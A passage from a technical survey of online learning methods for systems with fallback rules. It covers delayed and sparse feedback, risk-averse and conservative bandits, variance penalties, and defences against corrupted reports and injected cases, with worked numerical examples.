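Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a *sparse independent subsequence*, waiting for the outcome of one prediction before selecting the next. In the coin example, each coin then counts only once. EvOp follows the forecaster with the best worst-case score against its rivals. If one of the available forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some set of cases, EvOp's predictions eventually match them on those cases.

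"Eventually" may be a very long time. After a million predictions, only six coins have been revealed, so EvOp has at most six comparisons to learn from. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the time needed as very weak. If no forecaster is optimal, EvOp is not guaranteed to find the best one.

For a fallback rule, a useful check on how much evidence a system has is to count the decisions in a subsequence where each was made after the previous one's outcome was known. If reports always arrive 500 cases late, 10,000 cases contain about 20 such decisions. Using only those 20 would waste most of the data if the cases were independent, but it would be prudent if a single event, such as a change in the law, determined the outcomes of hundreds of cases at once.

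Faster methods exist for easier kinds of delay. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows that a single learner can adjust its step size even when delays have no upper limit, provided it has data on how late each piece of feedback is and how large each correction can be. The method treats every missing correction as if it were the largest possible. That works well when few outcomes are outstanding, but in the coin example about nine tenths of outcomes are still unknown just before each result arrives.

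### Risk-averse learning under change

Change also makes it harder to protect users from the worst outcomes, because the system has to keep re-estimating the tail of a moving distribution. *Risk-Averse Learning with Non-Stationary Distributions* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) studies this problem for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Its algorithm tries slightly altered decisions, estimates the CVaR of each from several observed costs, and moves towards decisions that lower it. The algorithm restarts at fixed intervals so that its step size and sampling can adapt to new conditions.

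Change here means how far the distribution of costs moves from one step to the next. For an outcome that is either success or failure, a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40% adds 0.20 to the total. If V is the total change over T steps, the bound on the algorithm's average regret per step shrinks roughly like (V/T)^(1/5) when the algorithm has enough samples. Ignoring constants, a single change of 0.20 in 10,000 steps gives 0.11, and a hundred times as many steps reduces this only to 0.05. If the distribution keeps moving by a fixed amount at every step, V grows as fast as T and the bound does not guarantee that average regret will fall.

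The algorithm observes the same decision several times in each step. One permitted schedule restarts every 100 steps and collects 100 outcomes in the first step, 99 in the second and so on, for a total of 5,050. If only 1% of outcomes were reported, collecting that many would take 505,000 cases, and conditions would have to stay the same while the algorithm collected the outcomes for each step.

An operator may also want to become more cautious when conditions worsen. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) allows the share of worst outcomes counted in CVaR to change over time. Its regret bounds depend on the total change in costs plus that in this share, so frequent adjustments to the level of caution make learning harder. Protecting against rarer outcomes also makes it harder. If the smallest share used falls from 50% to 5%, the part of the bound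 due to changing the risk level grows a hundredfold.

The 2025 algorithms do not restart. When they observe only costs, their regret per step has the same (V/T)^(1/5) rate as the 2024 method's, but V also includes changes in the risk level. If they can also observe how each cost would respond to a small change in the decision, the rate improves to (V/T)^(1/3). In both cases, taking more samples helps only up to a point, after which other errors dominate.

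In a simulation of parking prices over 500 steps, the target occupancy rose from 65% to 70% after step 200, and the share of worst outcomes averaged in the conditional value at risk (CVaR) rose from 50% to 80%. Both algorithms adapted to the new target, and the one with more information did so faster. Under the paper's formula for CVaR, averaging over the worst 80% is less cautious than averaging over the worst 50%, although the paper presents the larger share as more conservative.

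Each step of the simulation used eight samples, which is enough for a rough average across half of the outcomes. If the operator cared about the worst 5% instead, there would be a 66% chance that none of the eight samples fell in that range.

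## When an adversary chooses the data

Most methods for changing environments assume that nobody is deliberately changing the environment to work against the system. Researchers call settings without that assumption "adversarial", in two senses. In *worst-case analysis*, a theorem must hold for every possible sequence of rewards, whether or not anyone means harm. In the other sense, a real opponent studies the fallback rule and sends cases or reports that exploit it. A worst-case theorem protects against such an opponent only if the opponent's actions satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Many of these theorems assume that reported rewards are true, but an opponent can easily send false ones.

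### A budget rule without probabilities

Wu and colleagues adapt their budget rule to a setting where each alternative may earn anything between 0 and 1 in any round. Past rewards need not resemble future ones, so the rule doesn't use confidence bounds. Before round t, the system adds up the rewards it has earned and assumes that the next trial will earn nothing. If the total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits chooses the output. Otherwise, the system uses the default.

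Suppose the default earns exactly 0.60 in every round and α is 0.1. As with Conservative UCB, the first trial comes in round ten, after the system has earned 5.4 from the default. If the trial earns 1, the system can try again at once. If it earns nothing, the system needs nine more default rounds before the next trial. As with GenCB, the constraint holds with certainty.

The penalty is larger when an adversary chooses the data than when rewards are random. The standard algorithm's regret over t rounds grows roughly like √(Kt), where K is the number of alternatives, while the permitted loss grows like αμ₀t. The system no longer needs the default once the permitted loss exceeds the regret, at about t = K/(αμ₀)². Each default round before then may miss a reward of up to 1. Ignoring logarithms, the penalty is therefore of order K/(αμ₀)², compared with K/(αμ₀) for random rewards. In the example,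 1/(αμ₀) is about 17 and its square is about 278. Halving α doubles the penalty for random rewards and quadruples it for adversarial ones.

The bound is very loose once its constants are included. For two alternatives and δ = 5%, it exceeds the number of rounds played until about round 30 million. Wu and colleagues left open whether the larger penalty comes from their algorithm, their analysis or the problem itself. They note that an earlier algorithm has much lower regret but can break the constraint during the run.

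The rule also depends on the default's reward being fixed. If it varied, the system could not observe what the default would have earned during a trial. Suppose the default would have earned 1 in round ten, and the trial earned nothing. The default alone would have earned 6.4 in total, so the minimum would be 5.76, but the system would have only 5.4. A default that succeeds 60% of the time does not have a fixed reward, because what it earns varies from round to round.

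Sparse feedback makes the rule very cautious. A system could keep the guarantee by counting each unreported trial as earning nothing. But if only 1% of trials return a report, the system could then use the alternatives in only about one round in ten, however good they are.

### The price of staying close to the default

Some researchers replace the percentage constraint with a fixed limit on the system's total loss relative to the default, over any horizon. How much performance the system gives up to meet this limit depends almost entirely on whether it sees the rewards that other outputs would have received.

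With full feedback, the necessary loss is small, but common algorithms lose more. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) give an example in which two outputs take turns succeeding. Each earns half of the possible total, and so does any fixed mixture of them. Over T rounds, a typical algorithm keeps shifting weight of order 1/√T towards whichever output has just succeeded, which is always the one about to fail. With 10,000 rounds and a shift of 0.01, it gets 50 fewer successes than an even split.

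Any algorithm whose regret against the best output is of order √T must provably, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T against the average of all outputs. An algorithm with slightly higher regret against the best output, of order √T · log T, can keep its regret against a fixed mixture of outputs constant.

Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, extend this result to a default that may itself be a learning algorithm. Their method, (A,B)-Prod, combines the default with an ordinary learner as follows:

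1. Give the default a weight of 1 − η, which never changes, and the learner a weight of η.
2. In each round, follow the learner with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and the default otherwise.
3. Observe what both would have lost, and multiply the learner's weight by 1 + η · (default's loss − learner's loss).

The total weight starts at 1 and can't fall below the default's weight, 1 − η. Only the learner's mistakes reduce the total, so this floor limits the learner's expected loss relative to the default to at most ln(1/(1 − η))/η, which is at most 1.39 for η up to one half.

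The method's regret against the best fixed decision exceeds the learner's own by at most 2√(C · ln C), where C is an upper limit on the default's total loss. If the default fails in 4,000 of 10,000 cases, this bound is about 364 additional failures. The recommended η is then about 0.023, so the learner starts with very little influence. If the learner's loss were 0.05 lower than the default's in every round, it would take about 3,300 rounds for the learner to have as much influence as the default.

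When the system sees only the result of the output it used, guaranteeing a small fixed loss relative to one action means risking a much larger loss relative to another. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that if worst-case regret against one action is at most R, then worst-case regret against some other action is at least of order nK/R, where n is the number of rounds and K the number of actions. The bound holds for random rewards and therefore also for adversarial ones.

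The reason is that detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² trials of the alternative. If the alternative turns out to be worse by ε, those trials lose about 1/ε. A system that may lose only R therefore can't detect an advantage smaller than about 1/R, and missing such an advantage for n rounds loses n/R. For one alternative and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Permitted regret against the default | Smallest detectable advantage | Possible regret against the alternative |
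|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the system may gain none of the alternative's benefits. With full feedback, it can evaluate the alternative while using the default, so testing causes no loss.

A 10% constraint is much less restrictive over a long period. In the running example, it permits a loss of 600 over 10,000 rounds, far above the 100 at which the two regrets are equal.

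Sparse feedback increases the number of trials, and therefore the loss, needed for each comparison. If 1% of trials return a report, the system needs a hundred times as many trials as it would if every trial returned one, and a permitted loss of 100 yields only as much information as a loss of 1 would with full reporting. An operator can avoid much of this added loss by having reviewers grade outputs that the system did not deliver.

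### Why a variance penalty rules out vanishing regret

In *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman (2006) study a learner that divides its weight between outputs and sees all their rewards. They prove that, even with this full feedback, no such learner can make its regret vanish on every sequence if the objective is risk-adjusted performance, measured by either the Sharpe ratio or the mean minus the standard deviation.

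For the Sharpe ratio, they use three periods of equal length:

| | Reward in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Sharpe ratio after period 2 | After period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable output | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Steady output | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.24 |

To have a high ratio after period 2, the learner must have earned almost the same amount in every round. If its average after period 2 is 0.012 or more, its ratio is at most 6, compared with 10 for the steady output. If its average is lower, the jump to 0.05 in period 3 adds so much variation that its final ratio is at most about 1.38, compared with 1.94 for the variable output. So the learner falls well short either after period 2 or at the end, even if it knows the whole sequence in advance.

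The proof for the mean minus the standard deviation uses random rewards. A variable output earns 0 or 2 with equal probability in each of the first n rounds, then 1 in each of the next n. A steady output earns 0.25 in every round. After n rounds, the steady output scores higher, at 0.25 compared with about 0. After 2n rounds, the variable output has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so its score of 0.29 is higher than the steady output's 0.25.

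A learner that uses the variable output early scores lower than the steady output at the first check. A learner that stays with the steady output and then switches earns 0.25 for half the time and 1 for the other half. That gives a mean of 0.625, a standard deviation of 0.375 and a score of 0.25, so it falls short at the second check. Any compromise leaves a regret of at least about 0.01 at one of the checks, however large n is.

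With an ordinary objective, a learner that switches to a better output earns the same as that output from then on, and its early losses matter less and less. With a risk penalty, its earlier rewards still count as volatility because they differ from the new ones. This is the same penalty as for decision variance, but here the sequence of rewards can force the learner to incur it. A system that has long relied on its default is therefore penalised for switching to something better.

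Even-Dar and colleagues call their second score mean-variance, although it subtracts a standard deviation. Penalizing the variance itself creates the same problem when ρ is large enough. Suppose ρ = 5, one output always earns 0, and another earns 1 for n rounds and 0 for the next n. To match the best score after n rounds, the learner must earn close to 1 per round. Both outputs then earn 0, so after 2n rounds the learner has a mean of about 0.5 and a variance of about 0.25. Its score is about −0.75, while the output that always earns 0 has a score of 0. Earning less in the first n rounds reduces this shortfall but creates one after n rounds. Whatever the learner does, its score is at least 0.28 below the best at one of these two points, even though it never earns less than the output that always earns 0.

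### Weaker objectives and a test on stocks

Even-Dar and colleagues offer two weaker objectives that a learner can achieve. One allows different weights on the two sides of the comparison. For rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, an existing algorithm called Prod ensures that

1.11 · (its mean) − 0.47 · (its variance) ≥ 0.91 · (any output's mean) − 0.53 · (that output's variance),

apart from a term that vanishes over time. If the best output has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.005, a learner with the same variance is sure of a mean of about 0.016. The penalty in this comparison is weak, since the variance of such rewards can't exceed 0.01.

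The other objective penalises the squared difference between each reward and the average over a short window of recent rewards, such as the last 40. The learner subtracts this penalty from each output's reward and passes the result to a standard algorithm. The learner's regret then vanishes as long as the window is much shorter than √T.

If a system's reward per round rises from 0.25 to 1 halfway through 10,000 rounds, its penalty under the ordinary variance totals about 1,400. With a 40-round window, the total is about 8, because the old rewards soon leave the window. But a slow decline also adds almost nothing to the windowed penalty, so that penalty is a poor indicator of whether an output is getting worse.

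Even-Dar and colleagues tested four algorithms on 469 stocks from the S&P 500 over 1,632 trading days between 1999 and 2005. One of the four used the short-memory penalty with a 40-day window. At every positive learning rate they tried, all four did worse than a simple default that divided the money equally among the stocks every day. (These are corrected results. The version first published contained errors that overstated the performance of two of the algorithms.)

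The guarantees were too loose to prevent this. With K = 469 stocks and T = 1,632 days, √(ln K/T) is about 0.06. Even if no stock moved by more than 10% in a day, a bound of that order would allow a shortfall of about 0.6 percentage points a day, far more than the average daily return of an ordinary stock.

The results improved with negative learning rates, which move money away from stocks that have done well. At some of these rates, the short-memory algorithm made more money than the best single stock. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest that stock prices may tend to return to their average after a rise. They found these rates by looking back at a single dataset, so the result is weak evidence for using them in the future.

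Risk aversion also weakens the common defence of randomising choices so that an adversary can't predict them. Christianson and colleagues study a skier who can rent for 1 a day or buy at a fixed price, without knowing how long the season will last. Renting until the rent equals the price, then buying, costs at most twice as much as the best choice in hindsight. Choosing the purchase day at random lowers this ratio to about 1.58 on average. But if the skier counts only the worst fraction of random draws, the best achievable ratio rises back towards 2 as that fraction shrinks. In a related problem, where a seller decides when to accept a price, randomising has no benefit if the seller counts only the worst half of draws or less.

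### How an opponent can exploit a fallback rule

An opponent can gain just by making a system fall back when it doesn't need to. In the example with 20 contexts, each needless fallback in a context that favours B loses 0.20 successes. If the fallback is human review, the opponent can also create a backlog for everyone, as the San Francisco power cut did for Waymo's robotaxis.

A trigger that responds to losses has a similar weakness. Under Conformal Decision Theory with a 5% target, a system that already fails in 3% of cases becomes steadily more cautious if an opponent can cause failures in just over another 2%. The limit on average loss still holds, but that average excludes what users lose when they get the default.

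The reverse tactic is to make an unfamiliar case look familiar, so that the system acts when it should defer to a mentor or use its default. Tests on unfamiliar cases that arise by chance underestimate this risk. Suppose a detector misses one unfamiliar case in 1,000. If 100 such cases arrive by chance, the detector will probably catch them all. But an adversary who finds one case that gets through can send it repeatedly, so the detector may miss close to 100% of the adversary's cases.

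An opponent can also corrupt the feedback, and sparse feedback makes this much easier. Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time and the default 60%. If ten of the 50 reports on B are false successes and 22 of the 40 accurate reports are successes, B's average is 32 out of 50, or 64%, and the system selects B over the default. Among 50,000 reports, ten false successes would raise the average by less than 0.01 percentage points.

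A large number of reports doesn't help if the system divides them among many contexts. With 50,000 reports spread evenly over 1,000 contexts, each context has only 50, and an adversary can concentrate all ten false reports on a single context. Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, just as they don't reveal self-selection among raters.

An adversary can also report far more often than other users. Cider Chat's users rate only 0.6% of cases, so someone who submitted 0.6% of all cases and rated every one would supply about half of the ratings. An operator can remove this advantage by having trusted reviewers check a random sample of cases, but each report then costs more.

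False reports also undermine the budget rule. In the running example, ten false successes add 10 to the recorded rewards, enough to offset 18 further failures. The real rewards could then violate the constraint even though the recorded rewards satisfy it.

### Defences against corrupted reports

An operator who knows that at most k of n reports are false can defend against them by assuming that all k are false successes and removing them. With S reported successes, the success rate among the honest reports is at least (S − k)/(n − k). In the example with 50 reports, 32 successes give a lower limit of 22/40, or 55%, so the system keeps the default. B would need at least 35 successes to exceed 60%, before any allowance for sampling error. With 50,000 reports, removing ten would make almost no difference.

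The operator usually doesn't know k. When a learner chooses its own trials, a small amount of corruption can also make standard algorithms such as UCB discard the best option, as *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) points out. That paper improves on *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018).

For example, suppose B really succeeds 80% of the time, the default is known to succeed 60% of the time, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. With the margin √(2 ln T/n), B's upper bound falls below 0.60 after 52 failures in a row. If the first 52 reports on B are false failures, UCB never tries B again, so it gets no honest reports that could correct the mistake, and it loses almost 2,000 successes.

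The 2019 paper gives an algorithm with nearly optimal regret that doesn't need to know the amount of corruption in advance. It tolerates a significant amount of corruption with almost no loss of performance. The problem gets harder as the total amount of corruption grows, and ten false reports may matter little over 50,000 rounds but a great deal over 50. An algorithm designed for fully adversarial rewards would also withstand false reports, but its regret over T rounds grows like √T, rather than logarithmically, even when nobody interferes.

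### Abstaining when an opponent injects cases

Research on abstention addresses an opponent who controls some of the cases but cannot falsify the feedback. In the model from *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the correct output follows a fixed rule from a known class. Each case comes from either a fixed distribution or the opponent, and the learner can't tell which. The learner gives an output or abstains, and then sees the correct output.

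*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) counts wrong outputs in any round as errors in this model. It also counts abstentions on ordinary cases, but not on injected ones. The adversary may choose what to inject based on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct output changes from A to B at an unknown cutoff. If the learner has seen that A is correct at 0.40 and B at 0.45, it can abstain between those two numbers and answer everywhere else without making a mistake. An ordinary case falls into the gap only if it is closer to the cutoff than all earlier ordinary cases on its side. After t ordinary cases, the probability that the next one does so is at most 2/(t + 1). Over 10,000 ordinary cases, the learner therefore abstains on average at most about 19 times. Injected cases do not raise this bound, because they can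 only narrow the gap.

A learner that could not abstain would have to guess inside the gap, and an opponent could keep sending cases there.

Recent papers extend these guarantees. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) also considers noisy answers, and includes a guarantee of no wrong outputs with probability at least 1 − 1/T. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows how a learner can abstain less often by accepting some mistakes. Under one of its guarantees, the learner abstains at most twice in expectation on ordinary cases, while its mistakes grow in proportion to d · log T, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

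If the opponent chooses injections in advance, some of that paper's algorithms need ordinary cases only to arrive in random order, not to come from a fixed distribution. A steady drift in the kinds of cases would violate even this weaker condition.

In the cutoff example, an opponent can force an abstention in every injected round. The model includes no penalty for these abstentions, but if a real fallback sends each one to a human reviewer, the opponent can fill the review queue.

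The learner also needs to see the correct answers. If it sees them for a random 1% of cases, the limit on expected abstentions in the cutoff example rises from about 19 to about 940, almost a tenth of all ordinary cases. The 2026 paper on trade-offs also covers *censored feedback*, where the learner doesn't see the answer when it abstains. This fits a system that never learns what would have happened if it had acted.

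A false report causes more serious harm. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.70, and the learner knows only that it lies between 0.20 and 0.80. If an opponent falsely reports that B is correct at 0.30, the learner will give B for every case above 0.30, without abstaining. With cases spread evenly between 0 and 1, it will be wrong 40% of the time. If 1% of cases return feedback, the first report to contradict the false one will arrive after about 250 cases on average, by which time about 100 users will have received the wrong output.
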